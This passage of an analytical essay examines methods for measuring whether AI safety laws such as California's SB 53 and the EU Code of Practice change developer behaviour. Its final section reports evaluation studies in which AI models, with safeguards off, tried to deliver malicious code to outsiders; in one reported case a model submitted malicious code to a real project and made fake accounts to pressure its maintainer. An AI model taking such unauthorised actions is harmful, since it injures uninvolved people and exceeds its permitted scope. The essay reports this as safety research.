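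Comparing the groups before SB 53 applied shows how much this matters. From 2024 to 2025, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which are probably covered, lost an average of 13.5 points in the Transparency Index. IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Mistral, which probably aren't, stayed roughly level on average, although IBM gained 31 points and Mistral lost 37. A difference-in-differences calculation would put SB 53's effect at about −14 points, but California's governor signed the law only as the companies were finishing their corrections to the scores. Because the two groups were already moving apart, a similar gap in 2026 would not be evidence that SB 53 had made any developer more secretive.

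### Signing the Code of Practice is a choice

The Code of Practice seems to divide developers more cleanly, because the European Commission publishes the signatories' names, but the list changes. Kroet (2025) reported about 26 signatories on 1 August 2025. One version of the Commission's list has 28 names and another, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, has 21, with only 20 names on both. The big developers are on both lists, so the differences matter mainly for studies that include small companies.

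xAI is more awkward. It signed only the chapter on safety and security, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported, so it is a signatory for risk management but not for transparency or copyright. In the 2025 Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues count xAI as a signatory and find that signatories scored 11.2 points higher on average than the others. If we move xAI to the other group, the gap grows to 18.9 points. A single debatable label thus changes the result by more than many laws could hope to achieve.

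AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Midjourney, the other five companies in that edition, had not signed at all. They include every company in the index from outside the US and Europe, so the comparison also reflects differences between countries.

A more serious problem is that the AI Act binds signatories and non-signatories alike. Google, which signed the Code, can follow it to show that it complies with the Act, while Meta, which did not sign, has to show compliance in some other way. Comparing the two groups therefore measures what signing adds to the Act's effect. If the Act raised every developer's safety score by 8 points and signing added 1, the estimate would be 1, and we would miss nearly all of the law's effect.

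The estimate could even have the wrong sign. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. If so, the Act may put more pressure on companies that refuse to sign. Suppose it raises Meta's score by 10 points and the signatories' scores by 6. Subtracting Meta's gain from the signatories' gain would give −4, although the law improved safety at all of these companies.

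Comparing developers that signed the Code with those that didn't also introduces selection bias, because companies choose whether to sign. Signing brings legal certainty and less paperwork, and it requires little change if a company already does most of what the Code covers. Suppose six out of ten developers plan to improve their testing by 10 points on some scale, and they sign because the Code requires little more. The other four plan to improve by 2 points and don't sign. If signing adds 1 point, the signatories improve by 11 points and the others by 2. The estimated effect is 9 points, but 8 of those come from differences in what the companies already planned to do.

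Selection could also work in the opposite direction, because a company with weak practices has the most to gain from a lenient regulator. Mistral signed the whole Code, but the Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that the company still had not published a safety framework. So we can't assume that signatories are more careful, or correct for selection just by lowering the estimate.

According to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*, Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the company refused to sign the Code because it created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the AI Act. A company with this view of regulation may also choose to disclose less, whether or not it signs. Meta's refusal and its falling transparency could therefore both result from the same change in strategy, without either causing the other.

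### What the Transparency Index seems to show

The Transparency Index shows how easily such a comparison can produce an impressive number. Five signatories and one non-signatory, all large or well-known developers, appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions. The last column below shows the estimate we would get if that row's company were the only non-signatory.

| Company | 2024 score | 2025 score | Change | Signed the Code? | Estimate if it were the only non-signatory |
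|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Yes | −16.2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | Yes | −12.6 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Yes | −11.4 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | Yes | −1.8 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | No | +16.2 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | Yes | +25.8 |

The signatories lost (2 + 5 + 6 + 14 + 37) / 5 = 12.8 points on average, and Meta lost 29. The naive estimate of the effect of signing is −12.8 − (−29) = +16.2 points.

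A permutation test shows how unusual this result is. We label each company in turn as the non-signatory, keep all scores the same, and recalculate the estimate. If signing had no effect and the labels were random, each of the six results would be equally likely. The actual estimate and the one for Mistral are both at least 16.2, so we would see an estimate this large one time in three. If we also count negative estimates of at least that size, we include Amazon's, and the share rises to one half.

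With six companies, only one of them a non-signatory, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 6, or 17 percent. Even if Meta had lost all 60 of its points, the test could not have reached the usual 5 percent threshold. With one non-signatory, reaching it would take at least 19 signatories. Adding non-signatories helps much more, because the number of ways to assign the labels grows faster. Two non-signatories and five signatories give 21 ways, which is enough to reach the threshold.

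Choosing six companies also leaves out three that appear in both editions. IBM and Writer both signed, and they gained 31 and 16 points respectively. AI21 Labs did not sign, and it lost between 6 and 13 points. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) places it more than one standard deviation above the average, which means at least 72 points, and it scored 66 in 2025, so it lost at least 6. The upper limit is 13 because Wan's team calls its fall slight, in contrast to OpenAI's 14. With all nine companies, the estimate is between 15 and 19 points. Of the 36 ways to choose two non-signatories from nine companies, between 7 and 9 give an estimate at least as large as the real one, so chance could still easily produce this result.

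A bigger problem than chance is that the companies and researchers had prepared the 2025 reports before the Code appeared. Wan's team judged that the Code had not yet affected how much companies disclosed. If that is right, the comparison is in effect a placebo test, and the method fails it by estimating an effect of 16.2 points when the true effect was about zero.

Applied to the previous two editions, the same calculation would attribute a 7-point gain to the Code before it existed. From 2023 to 2024, Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gained 13 points on average, while Meta gained 6.

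Changes in the companies' products explain much of the difference. In 2024 the index assessed Meta's Llama 2, which came with a detailed technical report. In 2025 it assessed Llama 4, for which Meta published no such report. Mistral's assessed model had public weights in 2024 but not in 2025, and the company no longer earned any points for information about what went into the model. Both companies had made these decisions before anyone could sign the Code.

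A permutation test can't detect such causes. It assumes that each company was equally likely to be the non-signatory, but Meta chose not to sign. Even if the law had no effect, selection in a sample of a hundred companies could produce an estimate that would almost never arise by chance.

### American and Chinese developers

For SB 53, we can try comparing developers across countries. The AI Safety Index graded the same eight developers in its Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence for the first until 8 November 2025 and for the second until 3 June 2026, and the law took effect between those dates. Grades run from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and a step such as C to C+ is worth 0.3. The Summer 2025 scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025).

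| Developer | Country | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change since Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | US | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | US | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| Meta | US | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| xAI | US | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | Not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
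| Z.ai | China | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |

(Google DeepMind began in London and still has its headquarters there, but its parent company is American.)

The five American developers lost 0.08 points on average and the three Chinese ones lost 0.30. The naive estimate for SB 53 is −0.08 − (−0.30) = +0.22, a little less than one grade step. There are 56 ways to pick three "uncovered" developers from the eight, and 6 of them, or 11 percent, give an estimate at least this large. If negative estimates at least this large also count, the share rises to 14 of 56, or 25 percent.

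Here the test could have produced a result as low as 1 in 56, so its failure is a little more informative than before. But both averages fell, and the estimate is positive only because the Chinese developers' grades fell further than the American ones. To credit SB 53 with the difference, we have to assume that American grades would have fallen by 0.30 without it, as the Chinese grades did.

The earlier editions make that hard to believe. Between Summer and Winter 2025, before SB 53 applied, Z.ai's grade rose by 0.50 and DeepSeek's by 0.65, while the American average rose by 0.11, so the two groups were not on parallel trends. Much of the change in 2026 looks like a reversal of the Chinese companies' earlier gains.

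The sign of the estimate depends on the baseline. For the seven developers that all three editions graded, the estimate is +0.31 if we start from Winter 2025 and −0.15 if we start from Summer 2025. The Summer baseline predates the signing of SB 53, so companies had less reason to prepare for the law. The Winter baseline is closer to the law's start date, which leaves less time for other events to affect the grades. I see no good reason to trust either estimate. The panel of graders and the companies that answered the survey also changed between the last two editions, and the largest grade changes among American developers were at Meta, which began answering the survey, and xAI, which stopped.

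SB 53 may cover Chinese developers too. The law defines a frontier developer by what it has trained, so a foreign headquarters does not in itself exempt a company. Alibaba easily exceeds the revenue threshold, so whether the law covers it depends on training figures it doesn't publish. DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, and the law adds affiliates' revenue to a developer's own. California might find it difficult to enforce the law against a company in China, even if the law covers it.

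The EU obligations apply to both American and Chinese companies that offer their models in the EU, so they can't be used to separate the two countries. They may still affect the two groups of companies differently, because Alibaba and DeepSeek publish the weights of the models that the Transparency Index assessed, and the AI Act exempts free open-source models from most duties unless they pose systemic risk.

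China also has its own rules. Brookings lists a register of algorithms, requirements to moderate content, and security assessments for models that could mobilise public opinion. If these rules change a Chinese developer's score, the comparison measures the difference between two countries' laws:

*estimate = effect of SB 53 − effect of Chinese rules + difference in drift*

Suppose SB 53 raised American grades by 0.2 and a new Chinese rule raised Chinese grades by 0.3. If grades in both countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the estimated effect of SB 53 would be −0.1, and a reader could wrongly conclude that California had made its companies less safe. This problem could arise in practice because watermarking is one of the index's indicators and China has binding national standards for it.

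Later editions will have another confounder. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House pledge in September 2026 that focuses on independent audits and strong internal controls. All five American developers in the example, or their parent companies, signed it, and none of the Chinese developers did. If the American grades improve in the next edition, a comparison between the countries won't show whether SB 53 or the pledge caused it.

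### Mixing several developers into one

Instead of treating all uncovered developers equally, researchers could give more weight to those that most resemble a covered one. Synthetic control does this systematically. Let *Y₁* be the covered developer's score and *Y₂*, *Y₃* and so on the scores of uncovered developers, which researchers call donors. They choose weights *w₂*, *w₃* and so on that are never negative and add up to 1, so that before the law:

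*Y₁ ≈ w₂Y₂ + w₃Y₃ + …*

Researchers keep the weights fixed after the law begins and use the weighted mix of donors as the counterfactual. Suppose a covered developer scored 50 and then 56 in the two years before a law. One donor scored 40 and 44, and another scored 60 and 68. Neither is a good match, but their average is exactly 50 and 56. If the donors score 46 and 74 after the law begins, their average is 60. A covered developer that scores 65 has done 5 points better than its counterfactual.

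The method can work well when there are dozens of donors and a long history, as there were for American states and their data breach laws. No suitable mix of donors exists for the leading AI developers. An average can't be higher than its highest component, and the highest grade among the three Chinese developers in Winter 2025 was Z.ai's 1.12. Anthropic had 2.67, OpenAI 2.31 and Google DeepMind 2.08, so no combination of the Chinese developers comes close to any of them. Even xAI's 1.17 is slightly too high to match.

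Meta is the only American developer whose grade a mix can match, and that match was a coincidence. In Winter 2025, a mix of 80 percent Z.ai and 20 percent DeepSeek scores 0.8 × 1.12 + 0.2 × 1.02 = 1.10, exactly Meta's grade. In Summer 2026 the mix scores 0.80 and Meta 1.32, which would suggest that the law raised Meta's grade by 0.52. But the gap was nearly as large in Summer 2025, before SB 53 existed, when the mix scored 0.57 and Meta 1.06, a difference of 0.49.

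A researcher could drop the limits on the weights, or match changes in grades instead of their levels. Either makes a match easier to find, but the result then depends on assuming that developers with very different grades would respond alike to new events. More editions from before the law would be more useful, because with only one or two, many mixes of developers can fit by luck and little data remains to test them on.

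More donors would help too, but there are few candidates. The AI Safety Index first graded Mistral in Summer 2026, so Mistral has no grade from before SB 53. The Transparency Index includes smaller companies such as Writer and AI21 Labs, but its questions changed between 2024 and 2025. A good donor would build models about as capable as Anthropic's or OpenAI's without being bound by SB 53. But the law covers companies because they build such models, so any developer that closely resembles them is probably covered too. A developer the law doesn't cover might still copy the covered companies' safety practices, and then it would not show what would have happened without the law.

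### Just above and just below the threshold

If covered and uncovered developers differ too much as groups, those close to the threshold may differ less. A company with revenue of $510 million is probably much like one with $490 million, but SB 53 treats them differently. A regression discontinuity design uses this. Researchers plot the indicator against revenue or computing power, fit one line to the companies below the threshold and another to those above it, and measure the jump where the lines meet the threshold:

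*effect at the threshold = predicted indicator just above − predicted indicator just below*

A typical application is a scholarship for students who score at least 80 points on an exam. Students who score 79 and 80 should be similar in ability and background, so a later difference in their earnings probably comes from the scholarship. This works because thousands of students take the exam and none can control their score to the exact point.

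Very few companies are near either of SB 53's thresholds. At the revenue threshold, only developers that have also passed 10^26 operations are relevant, and Google, Meta and Microsoft are so far above $500 million that they are no guide to companies close to it. With two suitable developers on each side, a permutation test would have only six possible labellings, so its lowest possible p-value would again be 1 in 6. With three on each side there would be 20 labellings, and the p-value would reach 5 percent only if the actual labelling gave the most extreme result of all.

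Companies in a fast-growing industry also don't stay near a threshold for long. A developer whose revenue doubles from $400 million to $800 million is not covered one year and is well above the threshold the next. It will probably expect this and start writing a safety framework early. Its indicator then improves while it is still in the uncovered group, which makes the jump at the threshold look too small.

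Researchers also can't see where most companies fall relative to the compute threshold. If an outside estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, a model estimated at 8 × 10^25 operations might have used anything from 4 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26, so it could be on either side of the threshold. This design relies most on the models closest to the threshold, which are also the ones researchers are most likely to misclassify.

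Some companies may deliberately stay below the law's thresholds. Brookings reports that some observers worry developers could stop training just short of 10^26 operations or arrange their business to stay below $500 million in revenue. The compute threshold would be easier to avoid, because a company decides how long to train a model. It would still have to leave room for later fine-tuning, which counts towards the total. Few companies would turn away customers to escape a duty to publish documents, and splitting the business would not help much because the law counts affiliates together.

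Avoidance biases the result if careful and careless companies respond differently. Suppose six developers plan training runs close to the threshold, three slightly above it and three slightly below. The safety scores in each group are 50, 40 and 30, and the law changes none of them. The developer above the threshold that scored 30 then shortens its training run to fall below the threshold and avoid the law. The average above the threshold rises from 40 to 45, and the average below it falls from 40 to (50 + 40 + 30 + 30) / 4 = 37.5. The design shows an effect of 7.5 points, although no company has become safer.

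The shortened training run is an effect of the law. It might reduce risk, because the model is less capable, or increase it, because the developer no longer has to publish a framework. But a regression discontinuity design treats this developer as unaffected by the law, so it leaves out what may be the law's most important effect.

If many companies were near the threshold, researchers could look for an unusual cluster just below it. With only four, three or more would be below it 31 percent of the time (5 in 16) even if each were equally likely to be on either side, so that pattern wouldn't show that anyone had avoided the law. Internal plans for a training run would be better evidence, but companies rarely publish them.

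The EU's threshold for systemic risk is more promising because it is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and more developers can afford to train models of that size. The problem of hidden training figures remains. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, which could put some of the most worrying ones into the covered group, so researchers would have to analyse designated models separately. Even a convincing result would apply only to models near the threshold. It would not show how the law affected the largest developers, whose models are far above it and are the main reason for the law.

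## How much of the change would voluntary safety frameworks have produced anyway?

The largest developers, whose models are far above every legal threshold, had also made the most safety promises before any law bound them. Companies have since withdrawn some of those promises, and they may have made others because they expected regulation. Assuming that developers would have kept their promises anyway, and crediting a law only with what they did beyond them, could therefore understate the law's effect.

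### From the White House to SB 53

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have testers attack their models before release, protect model weights from theft, share information about risks, and report on what their models can and cannot do. The White House set no penalties and no way of monitoring progress. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulation on the same issues took effect.

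Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. It largely consisted of promises to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain dangerous ability, and to pause development if the company could not do so. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks, and 16 developers pledged to publish one at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Many developers published their first framework in February 2025, the month of the next AI summit, in Paris.

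In AGORA's copy of SB 53, California's legislators acknowledge that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks. Having SB 53 in force therefore can't have caused those frameworks to exist, though it could have changed their later content. However, the Seoul pledge didn't lead every signatory to publish a framework. Mistral signed it but still had no public framework in 2026.

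### Did companies keep their word?

The best evidence on whether companies kept such promises comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The paper splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checks for public evidence up to the end of 2024 that each of the 16 companies had met each one. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). Apple scored lowest at 13 percent.

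The five companies that Brookings names as covered by SB 53 (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta) averaged 76 percent, so a law could raise their average on this measure by at most 24 points. Some individual promises left much more room for improvement. The average score for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent, but the company scores it reports are inconsistent with that figure.) SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer secures its unreleased weights, so this is a sensible place to look for an effect.

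Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published, and most of the commitments did not require publication, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. If SB 53 led a company to describe its existing security for the first time, the company's score would rise even though its weights were no safer.

A high score also doesn't show that the White House commitments worked. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they had good commercial reasons to do anyway. Some companies scored points for watermarking audio and images because they had no models that produce either. The scores measure what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, whatever their reasons. They are a useful baseline, but they don't show how the companies' disclosures were changing.

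### Catching up, holding steady and rewriting documents

A law could improve on voluntary practice by making lagging developers catch up or by stopping leading ones from weakening their practices. It could also change developers' documents without changing what they do. The table shows invented scores for each case.

| Case | Before the law | After the law | After, had there been no law | Visible change | Law's effect |
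|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging developer catches up | 30 | 50 | 35 | +20 | +15 |
| Leading developer stops retreating | 80 | 80 | 65 | 0 | +15 |
| Only documents change: published promises | 50 | 70 | 50 | +20 | +20 |
| Only documents change: actual practice | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The law helps the lagging and the leading developer equally, but a before-and-after comparison shows no effect at the leading one. A researcher who scores only documents would measure the largest effect at the developer where the law achieves the least.

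Under SB 53, companies could change their written frameworks without changing their practices. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, points out that the law provides no systematic way to check whether companies follow their frameworks. California has to rely on the press, whistleblowers and its Attorney General's suspicions.

A law may work by keeping developers from weakening their frameworks, so the counterfactual has to allow for decline. Suppose a leading developer's framework scored 90, then 85, then 80 when a law took effect. If that trend continued, the framework would score 70 two revisions later. If it actually scores 74, the law's effect is +4, even though the framework got weaker. A downward trend is plausible, since most of the changes that Zhu traced weakened a commitment.

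Anyone who wants to defend a law can abuse this reasoning by saying that things would have been even worse without it, whatever the data show. Researchers should therefore specify the decline they expect before they see the later scores, and check it against promises that the law doesn't cover.

Promises about military work are one possible comparison, because SB 53 doesn't require companies to restrict it. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. All four still publish a safety framework, which SB 53 requires of large developers. We would expect this pattern if the law prevented retreat, but also if companies kept only the promises that cost them little, since publishing a document costs far less than turning down military contracts.

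### The retreat from promises to pause

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. That is a reason for caution about the institute's grades, but anyone can check its finding about the pledges against their wording.

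Anthropic announced its own change on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explain that the old pledge was weaker than it looked because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic has now replaced its default of strong future safeguards, which it might relax if others lacked them, with weaker ones that it will strengthen if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. It did not lower any safeguards already in place, so an indicator of current practice would show no change.

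Anthropic (2026) said it changed its safety policy because its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Semafor reported that an executive also said unilateral commitments made little sense if "competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

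Zhu notes that in April 2025, five months before California enacted SB 53, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. SB 53 can hardly have caused that change. It also didn't stop Anthropic's change, which came less than eight weeks after the law took effect, because the law still lets companies abandon promises if they publish a justification.

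The same Anthropic revision introduced regular reports on the risks of its models, including some models that it uses only internally. Williams and Freund observe that the content of these reports broadly matches what SB 53 and the EU's Code expect companies to report. A transparency law might therefore encourage companies to replace promises of restraint with promises of disclosure. If so, the law would have contributed to both a higher score on a disclosure index and a lower count of pause pledges.

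### Does enforcement make companies promise less?

SB 53 might even have caused some of the retreat, because a company has a reason to promise less when the state can sue it for breaking its framework.

In the first public dispute over SB 53, in February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as high. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework therefore required special safeguards against behaviour such as deception and sabotage, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods. Whoever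 is right, a cautious lawyer at another company might conclude from the dispute that vaguer promises carry less legal risk.

So far there is little sign that this has happened. In June 2026, almost four months after the accusation, OpenAI's current framework was still the version from April 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge from a policy that it calls voluntary, and it has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties. If SB 53 binds only the compliance framework, fear of enforcement gave Anthropic little reason to weaken the other document. (The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could still apply to both.)

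The fines are also small. A penalty of $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it, although a public lawsuit could do more damage. The EU can impose much larger fines, so fear of enforcement should influence companies' promises more there.

Competitive pressure also leads companies to promise less, but it should affect different promises than fear of enforcement does. A company worried about rivals has most reason to drop promises that are burdensome to keep, whether or not a court could enforce them, while one worried about enforcement has most reason to drop precise promises, even easy ones. Suppose a developer replaces "we will publish test results within 14 days" with "we aim to publish test results promptly", but still publishes them within 14 days. Competition can't easily explain that change, because the developer is doing the same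 work as before. If the developer weakens a burdensome promise that SB 53 doesn't cover, fear of enforcement can't easily explain it.

Pause pledges are a poor test because they are expensive to keep and, if they are part of a legally binding framework, also enforceable, so a company might weaken one for either reason. Timing may help show which, since weakening a pledge after lawsuits would suggest fear of enforcement, while doing so after rivals' releases would suggest competition.

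We can also check whether companies support rules that bind their rivals too, as we would expect if competition is what keeps them from acting voluntarily. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all endorsed the option of a pause, provided that competitors in several countries stop at the same time on verifiable terms. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but a year later asked California to go further. However, endorsing a pause doesn't require a company to do anything until the conditions are met, and one expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules could also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors.

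### Looking where practice fell furthest short

If a law makes lagging developers catch up, those with the furthest to go should improve most. A baseline gap design uses this prediction. It compares covered developers with one another, so it doesn't need any uncovered ones. Researchers measure how far each developer fell short of the legal standard before the law, and fit a line:

*change in score = a + b × gap + error*

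Here *a* is the change that all developers would have made anyway, and *b* is the share of the gap that the law closed. Suppose the standard corresponds to a score of 90, and four developers start at 80, 70, 50 and 40, leaving gaps of 10, 20, 40 and 50 points. If their scores rise by 5, 8, 14 and 17 points, the line fits exactly with *a* = 2 and *b* = 0.3. Researchers would conclude that the law closed 30 percent of each gap, or 9 points on average.

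The conclusion holds only if developers with larger gaps would not have improved more without the law, which regression to the mean makes unlikely. Every score depends partly on luck, such as whether the researchers found the right document. The lowest scorers are more likely to have had bad luck, which probably won't recur, so their next scores tend to rise. The highest scorers' next scores tend to fall for the same reason.

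Suppose two developers deserve a score of 70 in both editions and two deserve 50. In the first edition, luck adds 10 points to one developer in each pair and takes 10 from the other, so the scores are 80, 60, 60 and 40. In the next edition, without luck, they score 70, 70, 50 and 50. With a standard of 90, the gaps were 10, 30, 30 and 50, and the changes are −10, +10, −10 and +10. The best-fitting line has *b* = 0.5 and *a* = −15. A researcher using this design would conclude that the law raised scores by 15 points on average and that something else lowered them by 15, although no developer did anything differently.

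When nothing has really changed, the false slope has a simple formula:

*b = variance due to luck ÷ total variance of the first scores*

In the example this is 100 ÷ 200 = 0.5. In the White House study, the two scorers initially agreed on 75.6 percent of their judgements. If they made mistakes independently and equally often, one scorer's total for a company would have a standard deviation of about 6.4 points from luck alone. Scores across all 16 companies had a standard deviation of 19.5 points, so luck would account for roughly a tenth of the variance.

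Among the six highest-scoring companies, the standard deviation was only 6.9 points, and luck could account for most of the variance. The scorers settled their disagreements by discussion, which surely made the final scores more reliable. But even if that halved the effect of luck, luck would still account for about a fifth of the variance. The baseline gap design is therefore least reliable for the leading developers, whose scores are close together.

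We can test this with the AI Safety Index, which graded seven developers in all three of its latest editions. The gap here is a developer's distance from the top grade. Between Summer and Winter 2025, before SB 53 applied, *b* was about +0.19, so the lowest-graded developers improved most. Between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, when the law took effect, *b* was about −0.18, and the lowest-graded developers fell furthest. A temporary jump in the grades of DeepSeek and Z.ai is a more likely explanation for this reversal than the law ending a period of catching up. Meta and xAI began the second period with almost the same gap, yet Meta improved and xAI fell sharply.

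Researchers can reduce the problem by using two editions from before the law, the earlier one to measure the gap and the later one as the starting point for the change. Luck in the earlier edition then no longer affects the measured change.

Researchers can also compare promises instead of companies. In the White House study, companies scored 17 percent on protecting model weights. They also scored low, at 34 percent, on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, but SB 53 doesn't require such rewards. If both scores rise by similar amounts, regression to the mean or a general improvement could explain it. If only the score for protecting weights rises, the law becomes a more plausible cause.

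This design misses the law's effect on leading developers that would otherwise have weakened their safety practices. A developer that already meets the standard has a gap of zero, so the design assumes that the law had no effect on it.

### Promises made because a law was coming

Subtracting the frameworks that companies adopted before a law passed could understate the effect of regulation, even if voluntary practice were measured perfectly. Companies may have adopted frameworks partly because they expected regulation and hoped to shape it, soften it or be ready for it. Suppose 12 developers have frameworks, of which 5 would have published one without any prospect of a law, 5 more did so because they expected a law, and 2 did so only after it passed. Subtracting the 10 earlier frameworks leaves 2, which is the effect of passing the law when companies already expected it. Adding back the 5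 published in expectation of the law gives 7, the effect of regulation as a whole.

Anthropic says it hoped from the start that safety policies like its own would inform AI laws. In 2026 it named slow government action and an anti-regulatory climate among its reasons for restructuring its policy. If a company promises less when strong regulation looks unlikely, the prospect of regulation probably helped sustain its earlier promises.

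The timing of the first frameworks gives some support to the view that companies would have published them without a law. The cluster of frameworks in February 2025 coincided with a summit, not a legal deadline, and a California legislator had introduced SB 53 only the month before. The voluntary Seoul pledge is a good explanation for many of these frameworks. But the EU's AI Act had been in force for six months by then, and companies may have signed the pledge partly to show governments that a law was unnecessary.

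Legislators also drew on the existing frameworks, so a close match between a company's framework and the law may show only that legislators copied the company. Dates are also inconclusive, because a company may have written its framework before the law in expectation of regulation. In the example, 10 of the 12 frameworks came before the law and the other 2 came because of it. From those facts alone, a researcher could conclude only that regulation and the expectation of it produced between 2 and 12 of the frameworks.

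## How does fast capability change distort a measured effect?

A company can keep one safety framework for a year while it replaces its models several times. OpenAI's April 2025 framework was still current in June 2026, although the company had released GPT-5, GPT-5.3-Codex and other models in between. Framework scores over time track revisions of one document, while test scores compare different models. If a developer's test score rises from 70 to 80, a newer model has scored 10 points higher than an older one. The two models differ in skills, training data and safety training, as well as in the laws that applied when they were released.

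These differences can be very large. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with one permitted target. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) counted how often each model instead tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders, such as the people who maintain public software. The researchers switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

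| Developer | Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
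| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

A law that took effect between the releases of Mythos 5 and Opus 5 would seem to have cut attacks by 59 percentage points. If it had taken effect between the releases of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, it would seem to have raised them by 25 points.

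GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0 percent, but Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack was harmful or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack wouldn't work. GPT-5.5's score may therefore reflect limited skill more than restraint. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the rates rose in OpenAI's later models partly because more capable models run into fewer obstacles.

### When incidents rise under a law that works

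Greater capability affects incident counts in several ways at once. A more capable model can do more damage when something goes wrong, people give it more work, and evaluators test it harder. The number of recorded incidents is a product:

*recorded incidents = tasks × risk per task × share of incidents that someone records*

Suppose AI agents carry out 100 million tasks in a year and cause one incident per million, or 100 in all. A law then halves the risk per task, while the number of tasks grows fourfold. The agents now carry out 400 million tasks and cause 0.5 incidents per million, or 200 in all. The count has doubled, but it would have reached 400 without the law. To keep the count at 100, the law would have had to cut the risk per task by three quarters.

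Better detection makes the law look even worse. If actual incidents doubled from 100 to 200 in the second year, while the share that companies and regulators recorded rose from 50 to 80 percent, the official count would more than triple, from 50 to 160.

Testing can also cause incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of an exercise by the institute. The institute ran the exercise with internet access on and Anthropic's usual hacking safeguards off. In the worst case, which the institute identified in July 2026, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. If a law had led evaluators to run the same exercise 430 times, we would expect about 90 such runs instead of 9,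 even though the model would be no more dangerous. Laws that require more testing can therefore raise the incident count unless evaluators also make their tests more secure.

### When better training gets mistaken for the law

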